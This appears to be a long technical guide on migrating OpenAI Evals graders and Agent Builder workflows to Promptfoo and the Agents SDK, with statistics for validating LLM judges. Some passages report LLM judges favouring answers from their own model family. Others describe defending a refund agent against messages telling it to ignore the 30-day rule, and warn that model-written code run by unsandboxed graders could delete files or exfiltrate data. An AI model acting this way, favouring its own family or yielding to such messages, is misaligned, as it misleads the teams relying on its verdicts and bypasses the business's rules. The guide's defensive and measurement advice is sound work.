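Every team with a score grader has to change judges, whichever tool it moves to. OpenAI's guide listed nine models that could act as the judge, and OpenAI has scheduled all nine for shutdown:

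| Shutdown date | Grader models | Replacement OpenAI suggested |
|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2026 | `gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14` | `gpt-5.6-luna` |
| October 23, 2026 | `o1-2024-12-17`, `o3-mini-2025-01-31` | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| October 23, 2026 | `o4-mini-2025-04-16` | `gpt-5.6-terra` |
| December 11, 2026 | `o3-2025-04-16` | `gpt-6.1-sol` |
| January 14, 2027 | `gpt-4.1` and `gpt-4.1-mini` (both the April 2025 snapshots), `gpt-4o` (August 2024), `gpt-4o-mini` (July 2024) | `gpt-6-luna` |

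The October replacements come from a list OpenAI published in the summer, and newer models have come out since. The later replacements come from OpenAI's November list. These are general suggestions for anyone using the old models, and OpenAI didn't test them as judges for any particular eval.

The sample score grader in OpenAI's guide used o4-mini, so developers who copied it probably lost their grading model on October 23, eight days before their evals became read-only. Errors or sudden zeros in the final week of results may come from the missing model rather than the application.

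A team whose old judge is still available can compare it with a new one by using Promptfoo to run both models as judges on the same saved answers. This is possible until January 14 for GPT-4.1, but for only six more days for o3. After that, the team can still compare the new judge's scores with any it saved from the old one, but it can't use the old judge to score new answers. Agreement shows only that the two judges score similarly, and the old judge may have been wrong, so checking accuracy requires a separate comparison with human labels.

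Settings may not carry over either. OpenAI's guide allowed a temperature for judges without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, but not for reasoning models such as o3. GPT-6 Sol accepts a temperature only with reasoning turned off. For most judging tasks, keeping reasoning on is probably better than controlling the temperature.

### Python graders

A Python grader was a function called `grade` that took two dictionaries. `sample` had the model's output and `item` had the test case. The function returned a number. OpenAI ran the code on its own servers under these limits:

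- 256 kB of code
- 2 minutes per execution
- 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space
- two processor cores
- no network access

If a grader's code crashed or returned something other than a number, OpenAI recorded a score of 0, so a bug in the grader could look like a bad answer from the model. If the old results contain many exact zeros, the code is worth checking before moving it.

Promptfoo's *Python assertions* uses a function called `get_assert`, which receives the model's output and a `context` dictionary with the test case under `vars`. The safest way to move a grader is to leave the old function alone and add a short adapter below it. This file, `grader.py`, has a fuzzy-matching grader based on the example in OpenAI's guide:

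```python
from rapidfuzz import fuzz, utils

# The old grader, unchanged
def grade(sample, item):
    percent = fuzz.WRatio(
        sample["output_text"],
        item["reference_answer"],
        processor=utils.default_process,
    )
    return percent / 100

# The adapter for Promptfoo
def get_assert(output, context):
    score = grade({"output_text": output}, context["vars"])
    return {
        "pass": score >= 0.8,
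        "score": score,
        "reason": f"Similarity {score:.2f}, needs 0.80",
    }
```

The assertion in the configuration is then `type: python` with `value: file://grader.py`. The 0.8 is an example. A team should use the threshold from its old eval, which still works here because the code and the library are the same.

The adapter passes on only the text of the answer. OpenAI also gave graders parsed JSON in `output_json`, tool calls in `output_tools`, and audio, so a grader that uses any of those needs a longer adapter. OpenAI's servers had RapidFuzz 3.10.1, pandas 2.2.3 and fourteen other packages, and the team should install the same version of each one its grader imports. Promptfoo will find these packages if `PROMPTFOO_PYTHON` is set to the Python program they were installed for.

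#### Running grader code on your own machines

Promptfoo has no equivalent of OpenAI's limits. Its *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that custom assertions run without a sandbox and with the permissions of whoever started the test. A grader on a developer's laptop can therefore read that developer's files and use the network. In CI, it can read the API key that Promptfoo uses to call the model.

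This is usually acceptable for code the team wrote, since its other scripts have the same access. It becomes dangerous when a grader runs code written by the model. For example, a test of a coding assistant might run a function the model wrote and check the result. A bad function could do little harm on OpenAI's servers, but on a laptop it could delete files or send data elsewhere. It could also loop endlessly, without OpenAI's two-minute limit to stop it.

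Such a team should split the test into two jobs. The first calls the model and saves its answers without running them. The second uses the `echo` provider to grade the saved answers in a container with no network access, no API keys and its own time limit. Graders that call Python's `eval` on an answer need the same caution. Some developers use `eval` as a quick way to read a list or a number, which `ast.literal_eval` can do without running code.

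Edit access to the grader also matters more now, because anyone who can change `grader.py` and start the CI job can run their own code in it with the team's API key. Reviewers should read changes to graders as carefully as changes to the application.

### Combined scores

OpenAI's multigrader combined several graders using a formula. In the example from its guide, a model extracts a person's name and email address. A fuzzy match scores the name from 0 to 1, an exact match scores the email as 0 or 1, and the final score is their average.

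Suppose the correct name is "John Doe" and the model writes "Jon Doe". RapidFuzz's basic ratio gives 0.93 for the name:

| Name score | Email score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one has the wrong email address and the other has a completely wrong name. A threshold of 0.5 would accept both.

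OpenAI offered multigraders only for reinforcement fine-tuning, where partial credit helps a model learn from answers that are nearly right. In hosted Evals, each grader produced a separate result, so a team moving an eval shouldn't have a multigrader to translate. But it may find one in training code or want a combined score in Promptfoo.

Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* describes a weighted average. Each assertion has a weight, which is 1 by default. Giving the email a weight of 3 solves the problem above:

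```yaml
defaultTest:
  threshold: 0.5
  assert:
    - type: python
      value: file://name_score.py
      weight: 1
    - type: equals
      transform: JSON.parse(output).email
      value: "{{email}}"
      weight: 3
```

The score is now (name + 3 × email) / 4. An answer with the wrong email scores at most 0.25, and one with the right email scores at least 0.75, so any threshold between the two separates them.

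The `threshold` at the top of this example overrides the results of the individual assertions, so an answer with the right email passes even if the name is completely wrong. Leaving it out is usually better for a release gate, because every assertion then has to pass and a failure points to a specific mistake. The test could require at least 0.9 for the name and an exact match for the email, and "Jon Doe" would still pass.

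An assertion with a weight of 0 always passes and doesn't affect the combined score, but Promptfoo still records its value if the assertion has a `metric` name. A team can use this to keep an old similarity score in the results without blocking a release while it works out a new threshold.

Some multigrader formulas used functions such as `min` or `sqrt`. Promptfoo's weights can't reproduce these formulas, but a team can write a scoring function in Python or JavaScript and name the file under `assertScoringFunction`. Each assertion then needs a `metric` name so that the function can find that assertion's score. Promptfoo's derived metrics also accept formulas, but Promptfoo calculates them after the eval finishes, so they are better for reports than for deciding whether an answer passes.

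## Checking that the new tests can be trusted

A matching pass rate doesn't show that a rebuilt test grades answers the same way as the old one. If hosted Evals and Promptfoo both report 85% on the same 200 answers, each has passed 170, but they could still disagree about 60. The new grader could pass all 30 answers that the old one failed and fail 30 that the old one passed, and these differences would cancel out in the total.

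A change in the pass rate is also hard to interpret, because a team has often switched models, reworded the prompt and rebuilt the grader by the time it runs its first eval in Promptfoo. If the rate falls, any of these changes could be responsible, or the model may just have given slightly worse answers on that run. In its migration guide, OpenAI advises customers to validate every rebuilt grader, especially an LLM judge, before using it to decide whether an application has gotten worse.

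### Changing one thing at a time

The best place to start is with the old answers. If the team scores its saved answers with the new grader, the application's model and prompt can't affect the result. The team can then generate new answers, changing one more thing at each step:

| Step | Answers to grade | Likely cause of changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saved answers from the old run | The grader |
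| 2 | New answers from the old model and prompt | The Promptfoo setup, or normal variation between runs |
| 3 | New answers from the new model, with the old prompt | The model |
| 4 | New answers from the new model and prompt | The prompt |

Step 1 needs a file that contains the answers. The run summary in OpenAI's guide has only pass and fail counts, so a team that saved only that summary can't rescore anything. OpenAI's record for each test case has the answer under `sample.output`, the test case under `datasource_item` and the old verdict under `results`.

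The number of records should match the total in the run summary. It's also worth opening a few to check for blank answers, because OpenAI listed the answer text as optional. The documented format has no field for tool calls, so a team that tested an agent's actions may find only the agent's messages.

The `echo` provider from the threshold comparison can feed these answers to the new grader. According to Promptfoo's *Echo Provider*, model-graded assertions still call their judge, so those tests cost money to run.

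Step 2 isn't possible if OpenAI has retired the old model. The team can instead compare the messages Promptfoo sends, word for word, with those in the old records, and check that settings such as temperature match. This should reveal a blank ticket or a missing instruction that the team might otherwise mistake for a fault in the new model.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 200 saved answers from a support assistant, and its old model grader passed 170 of them. The rebuilt grader fails 12 of those 170 and passes 4 of the other 30:

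| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader passed | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| Old grader failed | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The pass rate falls from 85% to 81%. The two graders agree on 158 + 26 = 184 answers, or 92%.

That sounds high, but two graders that pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the two graders' verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer 0.85 × 0.81 of the time and both would fail it 0.15 × 0.19 of the time:

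```text
chance agreement = 0.85 × 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.19 = 0.717
kappa = (0.92 − 0.717) / (1 − 0.717) = 0.72
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. By a widely used convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. The two graders that disagreed about 60 answers had identical pass rates, but their kappa was −0.18, which is worse than chance.

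McNemar's test checks whether the new grader is stricter overall. It uses only the 16 answers on which the graders disagree. If they were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

```text
p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 = 0.077
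```

The numbers in parentheses are how many of the 65,536 possible sequences have zero, one, two, three and four heads. Doubling their sum includes splits that are just as uneven in the other direction. So equally strict graders would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

This isn't significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends mid-p for small tests, a less cautious version that counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. Here mid-p gives 0.049, just under the cutoff. Since two reasonable versions of the test fall on either side of the cutoff, the team shouldn't base its conclusion on the cutoff. The results give the team good reason to suspect that the new grader is stricter, but they don't prove it.

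McNemar's test can't show which grader is right, so someone should read all 16 answers the graders disagreed on, ideally without knowing which grader passed them. If 10 of the 12 new failures are real mistakes, such as a wrong refund period, the old grader was too lenient, and the team should keep the new one and accept the lower pass rate. Loosening the new grader to get back to 85% would make it miss those mistakes again. If most of the 12 answers are fine, the team should fix the new grader's instructions and score all 200 answers again. If several people read the answers and can't agree, the rule is probably unclear.

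The four new passes deserve particular attention because a wrong pass can let a fault reach customers. It's also worth reading about 20 of the 158 answers that both graders passed, since both may have missed the same mistake.

Some of the 16 disagreements may come from the new judge giving different verdicts on the same answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on a repeat 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% of the time at 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, one of the judges that hosted Evals offered, the rates were 13.9% and 7.9%. A team can measure this by scoring the same 200 answers three times with caching off. If 10 verdicts change between identical runs, a difference of 16 between the old and new graders isn't surprising.

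### Setting a release threshold

The application's answers also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, using three models and two sets of agent software. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. A team that ran each version once could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement.

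Setting the temperature to 0 didn't solve the problem, as one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A temperature of 0 can also make the test less realistic, so an application that runs at 1 in production should be tested at that setting. The average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1 to 0.

These were difficult tasks with many steps, and sorting help desk tickets should vary much less. Each team has to measure its own variation, which Promptfoo can do with one extra option:

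```bash
npx promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache --repeat 5 -o repeat.json
```

Suppose a team runs its current, accepted version five times on 200 cases and gets 178, 183, 180, 176 and 181 passes. (These numbers are invented too.) The average is 179.6, or about 90%. A 90% threshold would have blocked two of these runs, although nothing had changed. If that happens often, developers will start rerunning the job until it passes.

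A better threshold is two standard deviations below the average, which allows for normal variation. The standard deviation measures how far results typically are from the average. For these five runs it is 2.7 passes, which puts the threshold at about 174 passes, or 87%. An unchanged application should rarely score below that. A version that averaged 170 passes would fail about nine times in ten if its results varied by the same amount. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so the team should revisit the threshold after a month of releases.

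Rerunning only the failed cases and counting any new passes is a mistake. If the model answers each ticket correctly 90% of the time, giving it a second try on the failures raises the pass rate to 99% without improving anything for customers, who get only one answer.

Repeated runs also help find unreliable cases. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, an agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. For a task such as canceling the right order, the second number may matter more.

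If a release check has 20 tickets that must always pass and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, at least one will fail in about a third of runs. Lowering the threshold would defeat the purpose of these tickets, so the team should make the application more reliable, for example by handling those requests with fixed rules instead of a model.

#### How many cases are enough?

Repeated runs on the same 200 tickets measure how much the answers vary, but not how well those tickets represent the ones customers will send next month. A confidence interval helps with that, as long as the tickets are a random sample of real ones. It gives a range of true pass rates that fit the observed result. Arawjo notes that Promptfoo doesn't report one, and recommends the Wilson interval for small pass/fail tests:

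```text
center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here `p` is the pass rate, `n` is the number of cases, and `z` is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is the center plus or minus the margin. For the 162 passes out of 200 in the worked example, it runs from 75% to 86%.

The same formula shows what different numbers of cases can detect:

| Test cases | 95% interval if 90% pass | Highest result clearly below a true rate of 90% | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure at least once |
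|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 15 passes (75%) | 18% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 171 passes (85.5%) | 87% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 881 passes (88.1%) | Over 99.9% |

Twenty cases can show that something is badly broken but not much else. With 200, a team can notice a moderate drop, though not reliably. The true pass rate would have to fall to about 83% for a run to have a four-in-five chance of 171 or fewer passes. Detecting a drop of two or three percentage points takes a thousand cases or more, and most teams don't have that many labeled examples.

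Comparing the old and new versions on the same cases can detect smaller changes than comparing average pass rates, because the effect of tickets that are hard for both versions cancels out. McNemar's test works here too. If six cases go from pass to fail and none go the other way, the exact p-value is 0.03. Those six cases are a 30-point drop in a 20-case test and a three-point drop in a 200-case test. The average pass rates alone would not clearly show the three-point drop.

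Averaging several answers to each question helps further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in the model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of its examples, averaging 36 answers per question would let a team detect differences about a quarter as large. Few teams will pay for 36 answers per question before every release, but some may be able to afford three or five.

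But running 200 tickets five times doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases. If the test set has no tickets about printers, five runs won't reveal that the model sorts them badly. Putting `n = 1,000` into the formula would make the interval far too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by treating all rewordings of a question as one unit. The simplest equivalent for a support team is to average each ticket's five results and count the ticket as one case. If the release gate itself uses `--repeat 5`, `EXPECTED` in `check_results.py` still has to be five times larger, since the script counts every answer.

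### Checking a model grader against people

Because the old grader may have been wrong, a team also has to compare a new model grader with human labels.

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples. That is a reasonable start, but a random sample of that size contains few failures. If 85% of answers are good, 50 examples include only seven or eight bad ones. If a judge caught seven out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad answers it catches would run from 53% to 98%, which is too wide to show that the judge is reliable. It's better to add known failures until the set has at least 30 or 40 bad answers.

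Two people should work separately, as when relabeling production logs, but here both should label every answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a good small example, in which six people labeled 90 model responses for rule violations, two people per response. The LLM judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

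The team should use about half of the labeled answers to improve the judge's instructions and save the other half for a final check. Otherwise, someone can keep adjusting the instructions until they suit those particular answers. The final check should report two numbers separately:

- the share of bad answers that the judge fails
- the share of good answers that the judge wrongly fails

High overall agreement can hide poor results on the bad answers. Suppose people and a judge each fail 7 of 200 answers, but only 2 answers are failed by both. They agree on 190 answers, or 95%, yet the judge has missed five of the seven bad ones, and kappa is only 0.26. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for data like this because it can collapse when nearly every case has the same label. That is a fair objection when the aim is to describe agreement in general, but for a release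 gate the low number is a useful warning, and the two shares above show the cause.

#### Correcting the pass rate

Even a judge that usually agrees with people can give a misleading pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 81% of 200 answers. People then label a random 50 of them and pass 37, while the judge passed 41. The judge's pass rate on that sample is 8 percentage points too high, so a better estimate for all 200 answers is 73%.

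Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Arawjo has adapted for small evals, builds on this idea. It also adjusts how much weight the judge's scores receive and calculates the remaining uncertainty. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, does this automatically if there are at least 50 judge-scored answers and 15 human labels. The human labels must come from a random sample, so this calculation should leave out the extra bad answers collected for the catch rate.

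In Arawjo's simulations, comparing two systems by uncorrected judge scores was unsafe even when the judge agreed closely with people. With ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". With pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but never removed it. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still favor one system's style on the rest, and that small preference may account for the whole difference between the two scores.

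### What studies have found about LLM judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 medical studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The result depends on how many experts the judge must agree with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

The largest of the recent studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers general tasks. It tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people say which of two answers they prefer, the judges' agreement with people was mostly between 80% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would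 give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentage excludes ties but kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the rest.

On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Hosted Evals offered both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges. They scored 0.31 and 0.49, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. So when a newer judge disagrees with the old one, the old one may well be wrong. Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, so a judge's public score is a weak guide to how it will do on a team's own task.

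Some judges favor an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when the test was repeated, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is fair. This bias matters only when a judge compares two answers. A team using such comparisons should run each one in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes.

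Older research found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect, with correlations below 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict. But they used only one set of instructions and turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, so a team whose assistant has recently become wordier should still check how its judge scores a few long, bad answers.

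**Judges can favor answers from their own model family**, and this bias is the most relevant to pass/fail graders. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges on yes/no criteria that a program could also check, so the right verdict was known. GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts about computer code, but it was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Most other judges showed a much smaller effect on the same task, and a couple showed none. On a test of following simple instructions, the effect was statistically clear for only two judges.

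Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference could shift scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. That evidence is weaker because they compared each judge with a majority vote of five models, not with doctors.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study. Judges seem to favor the way their own answers are written, whether or not they know who wrote them.

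When a team is only checking a new prompt, some of this bias will be the same before and after the change, although the judge may still miss real failures. The bias matters more when the team switches models. If it moves an application from Claude to GPT-6 Astra and uses GPT-6 Sol as the judge, part of any improvement in scores could come from the judge favoring its own model family. A judge from a company that made neither model is safer. The team could also use a majority vote of judges from several companies, though Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced the bias without eliminating it.

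### When no old results survive

A team that has lost its old answers can't tell whether the new grader matches the old one, but it can still check whether the new grader works, which is more useful.

First, people label a fresh set of answers from the current application, following the same procedure as for any model grader. For exact-match tests, people label the inputs instead, because even a perfectly reliable rule gives wrong verdicts if the expected answers are wrong.

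Next, the team copies 20 good answers and puts one error in each copy. They might change a 30-day refund period to 60 days, remove a safety warning, or swap in someone else's order number. The grader should pass every original and fail every altered copy. The test includes the originals because a grader that failed every answer would also catch all the errors.

The changes used to plant errors should be small, because a judge can do well on typical answers and still miss the subtle errors a team most wants to catch. In one study in the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when checking ordinary medical concepts, with a kappa of 0.78, but its kappa fell to 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. Even if a judge catches 20 out of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for its detection rate extends down to 84%. Planted errors are also often easier to spot than real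 ones, so the team should add real failures as customers report them.

The grader should also find no difference where there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model. A team can do the same by running the unchanged application twice and comparing the results case by case. If McNemar's test suggests a clear difference, something in the setup, such as the judge or the cache, has probably changed between the runs.

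Once the grader passes these checks, the team can run the current application five times and record the average score as its new baseline. The record should include the date, the prompt, the model snapshot, the judge, the test cases, the Promptfoo version and every answer. Charts should start a new line at the new baseline. If the cases and the grader are different, a fall from 92% on the old test in September to 86% on the new one doesn't mean the application has gotten worse.

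A new baseline also doesn't mean the application is good enough. If the application was already giving customers wrong refund periods in October, the baseline will include those mistakes, and later versions can match it while repeating them. Before accepting the baseline, someone should read its failures and decide which ones the team must fix. The hamel.dev *evals faq* recommends spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, and moving to a new testing tool counts as one.

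## Moving Agent Builder workflows

Agent Builder was a visual editor on OpenAI's platform where people built agents by dragging and connecting steps, called nodes. One node might have a model classify a customer's message, and the next might send refund requests and complaints to different nodes. OpenAI stored the workflow and ran it on its own servers, so a company could offer an agent without writing much code.

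OpenAI launched Agent Builder in beta on October 6, 2025, with praise from two early customers. Ramp, a finance software company, had built a buyer agent in a few hours, and LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, had built a work assistant in less than two hours. Both liked that engineers could work on the same diagram as colleagues from other departments. The shared diagram may be harder to replace than the hosting, because a lawyer who could follow it may not be able to read the program that replaces it.

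On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both Agent Builder and Evals. Agent Builder had launched less than eight months earlier. The current version of OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the product "shut down on November 30, 2026", which makes it more likely that Evals also closed on schedule.

### What the export contained

Until the shutdown, a developer could open a workflow, select **Code** and then **Agents SDK**, and copy the workflow as a TypeScript or Python program. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* warned that this did not convert the workflow graph or guarantee that every behavior would stay the same.

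The export also didn't include everything the workflow depended on. For example, a file search node referred to documents by the ID of a store on OpenAI's platform, so the exported code doesn't contain the documents. The developer has to set up logins, permissions and hosting again.

A colleague may have copied the code before November 30, even just to see how it worked, so it's worth asking around. An old copy may be missing later changes, but starting from it is better than rebuilding the workflow from memory.

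### Rebuilding without an export

OpenAI recommends that teams without an export work from notes or tests and write down what each node did for the application. They should also record what happens on every branch, including when a tool fails or a user declines an action.

Some evidence of the old workflow may survive elsewhere. OpenAI's *Trace grading* says that developers could find traces of Agent Builder workflows on the dashboard under Logs > Traces "during the transition window". A trace is a log of an agent's decisions and tool calls. The traces may have disappeared with Agent Builder, but checking takes a minute. The company's own systems should also have records of the agent's requests to them.

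Suppose a shop's support staff used Agent Builder for refunds. An employee pasted in a customer's message, and the workflow went through these nodes:

1. **Guardrails** checked the message for attempts to manipulate the agent.
2. **Agent** picked out the order number and the amount requested.
3. **MCP** looked up the order. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to other software.
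4. **If/else** turned down orders more than 30 days old.
5. **Human approval** asked the employee whether to issue the refund.
6. **MCP** issued the refund.
7. **Agent** wrote a reply to the customer.

The diagram shows what happens when everything works. The written requirements also need to cover the other cases:

| Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The order is 10 days old and the employee approves | One refund for the right amount |
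| The employee declines | No refund, and no message promising one |
| The order is 31 days old | No refund, and no request for approval |
| The order lookup fails | No refund; the employee sees an error |
| The refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost | No second refund |
| The message tells the agent to ignore the 30-day rule | The rule still applies |

The team should also decide who gives approval. According to OpenAI's *Node reference*, the approval node asked the person using the chat. That works when employees run the workflow, but if the shop had put it on its website, customers would have approved their own refunds.

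The old workflow's behavior isn't always worth copying. In the forum thread *User approval node resulting in Workflow failed*, a user reported that test runs repeatedly failed at the approval step. If a workflow had a fault like this, the requirements should describe what the team wanted it to do.

### Running the workflow with the Agents SDK

With the Agents SDK, the workflow becomes a program that the company runs itself. Most nodes have a simple counterpart in the code. An agent node becomes an agent, if/else and while nodes become `if` and `while` statements, and a set state node becomes a variable. The approval node becomes a setting on the tool that needs approval.

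This Python version of the refund workflow, `refunds.py`, uses the approval method from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. It leaves out the guardrail to keep the example short, and `shop` stands for the company's own code:

```python
import asyncio

import shop
from agents import Agent, Runner, function_tool

@function_tool
async def look_up_order(order_id: int) -> str:
    order = await shop.get_order(order_id)
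    return f"Total: {order.total}. Age in days: {order.age_days}."

@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
async def issue_refund(order_id: int, amount: float) -> str:
    order = await shop.get_order(order_id)
    if order.age_days > 30 or order.refunded or amount > order.total:
        return "Not refunded: the order does not qualify."
    await shop.refund(order_id, amount)
    return f"Refunded {amount} for order {order_id}."

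agent = Agent(
    name="Refund agent",
    model="gpt-6-sol",
    instructions=(
        "Look up the order first. Request a refund only if the order "
        "is at most 30 days old. Then draft a reply to the customer."
    ),
    tools=[look_up_order, issue_refund],
)

async def handle(message: str) -> str:
    result = await Runner.run(agent, message)
    while result.interruptions:
        state = result.to_state()
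        for request in result.interruptions:
            answer = input(f"{request.name} {request.arguments}? (y/n) ")
            if answer == "y":
                state.approve(request)
            else:
                state.reject(request)
        result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
    return result.final_output

if __name__ == "__main__":
    print(asyncio.run(handle("Order 1182 arrived broken. Please refund $40.")))
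```

When the model calls `issue_refund`, the SDK pauses the run before executing the tool and returns a list of `interruptions`. The program shows each request to the employee, records the answer, and resumes the same run. If the employee might take hours to answer, the program can save the paused state and resume from it later.

OpenAI's own example approves every request automatically. This keeps the example short, but a developer who copied it into a live application would have an approval step that never stops anything. The example also checks for requests only once, so it would miss a second one after the run resumes. The `while` loop above handles both problems.

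The model chooses which tools to call, so it could request a refund without looking up the order. `issue_refund` therefore checks the 30-day rule itself. An employee may occasionally approve a refund that the tool then refuses, but a persuasive message can't get an old order refunded. If the steps must always run in the same sequence, the developer can call them from ordinary code and use the model only to read the message and write the reply.

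Guardrails need more care to move. In Agent Builder, a guardrail node could check the output of any earlier node. In the SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the team puts a classifier in front of the refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent won't run. OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tool that takes the action. A guardrail can also run at the same time as the agent it protects. Setting `run_in_parallel=False` makes the guardrail run first, which keeps the old order.

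### Moving the workflow to ChatGPT

A workspace agent may be easier for a team without developers. This option requires a ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace with permission to create agents, according to OpenAI's migration guide. OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* also lists the Teachers plan, but still describes the product as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the feature was off by default for Enterprise workspaces at launch, so an administrator may have to turn it on.

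To convert a workflow, someone creates a new agent and pastes in this prompt, followed by the exported code or the written requirements:

```text
Please help me convert this workflow into an agent:
```

ChatGPT writes the new agent's instructions and points out behavior that needs changing. The user then connects the apps and sets their permissions, tries old cases in **Preview**, and selects **Create** only when the results are right.

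The approval step can carry over. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* explains that the agent can be set to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email. The shop would still need to connect its refund system and check that the permission setting covers refunds.

The if/else node is a bigger problem. OpenAI warns that workflows with "strong determinism at their core", meaning those that must always follow the same rule in the same way, may not migrate faithfully. In Agent Builder, the software checked the 30-day limit, but in a workspace agent the limit becomes an instruction to the model. The model will probably follow it for most orders but might make an exception for a sympathetic customer on day 31. The shop can avoid this by enforcing the limit in the refund system.

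### Starting again on the Agents API

On September 10, 2026, three months after announcing the end of Agent Builder, OpenAI released another way to run agents on its servers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a public beta in which OpenAI runs the same harness that powers its coding agent, Codex. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and keeps track of its work. Users pay only for the tokens and tools their agents use, including OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, which are isolated computers where agents run code.

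An Agent Builder export won't run on the Agents API, because the exported code is for the Agents SDK. The shop would have to write a new agent from its requirements, but its own application could still run the refund function, with the 30-day rule and the approval check inside it.

The Agents API is for long tasks, such as investigating a server failure, where the agent may work for hours and need its progress saved. A refund takes seconds, so the shop would gain little. The shop might not be able to use the API anyway, because it offers data residency only in the United States and doesn't support Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's option for not storing customer data. Both limits apply even if the shop runs the sandbox on its own machines.

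| | Agents SDK | Workspace agent | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported code | Runs after setup and testing | ChatGPT uses it as a description | Does not run |
| Where the agent runs | The company's application | ChatGPT | OpenAI's servers |
| 30-day rule | Fixed in code | An instruction, unless the refund system enforces it | Fixed if it's in the refund function |
| Approval step | Kept, but the team builds the buttons | Kept as a permission setting | The team builds it |
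| Who can use it | Anyone the application serves | People with access to the agent | Anyone the application serves |
| What the shop loses | The diagram and free hosting | The fixed order of steps | The exported code |

The Agents SDK is the best choice for this workflow because a refund involves money and a strict rule. A workspace agent would suit a more flexible task, such as summarizing the week's refund requests for a manager.

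### What happened to ChatKit

ChatKit, the chat window that companies embed in their products, still works, but many companies used it with a workflow that OpenAI hosted through Agent Builder. OpenAI no longer hosts those workflows, so the chat window may still appear on the page, but users' messages will get no reply.

In *ChatKit*'s hosted setup, a company used its own server to request a chat session from OpenAI and send the ID of an Agent Builder workflow. Searching the company's code for `chatkit/sessions` and for IDs that start with `wf_` should find every chat window that needs a new backend.

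OpenAI's *Advanced integrations with ChatKit* describes what the company has to build instead:

- a server that passes each message to the agent and streams back the answer
- a web address where the chat window can reach that server
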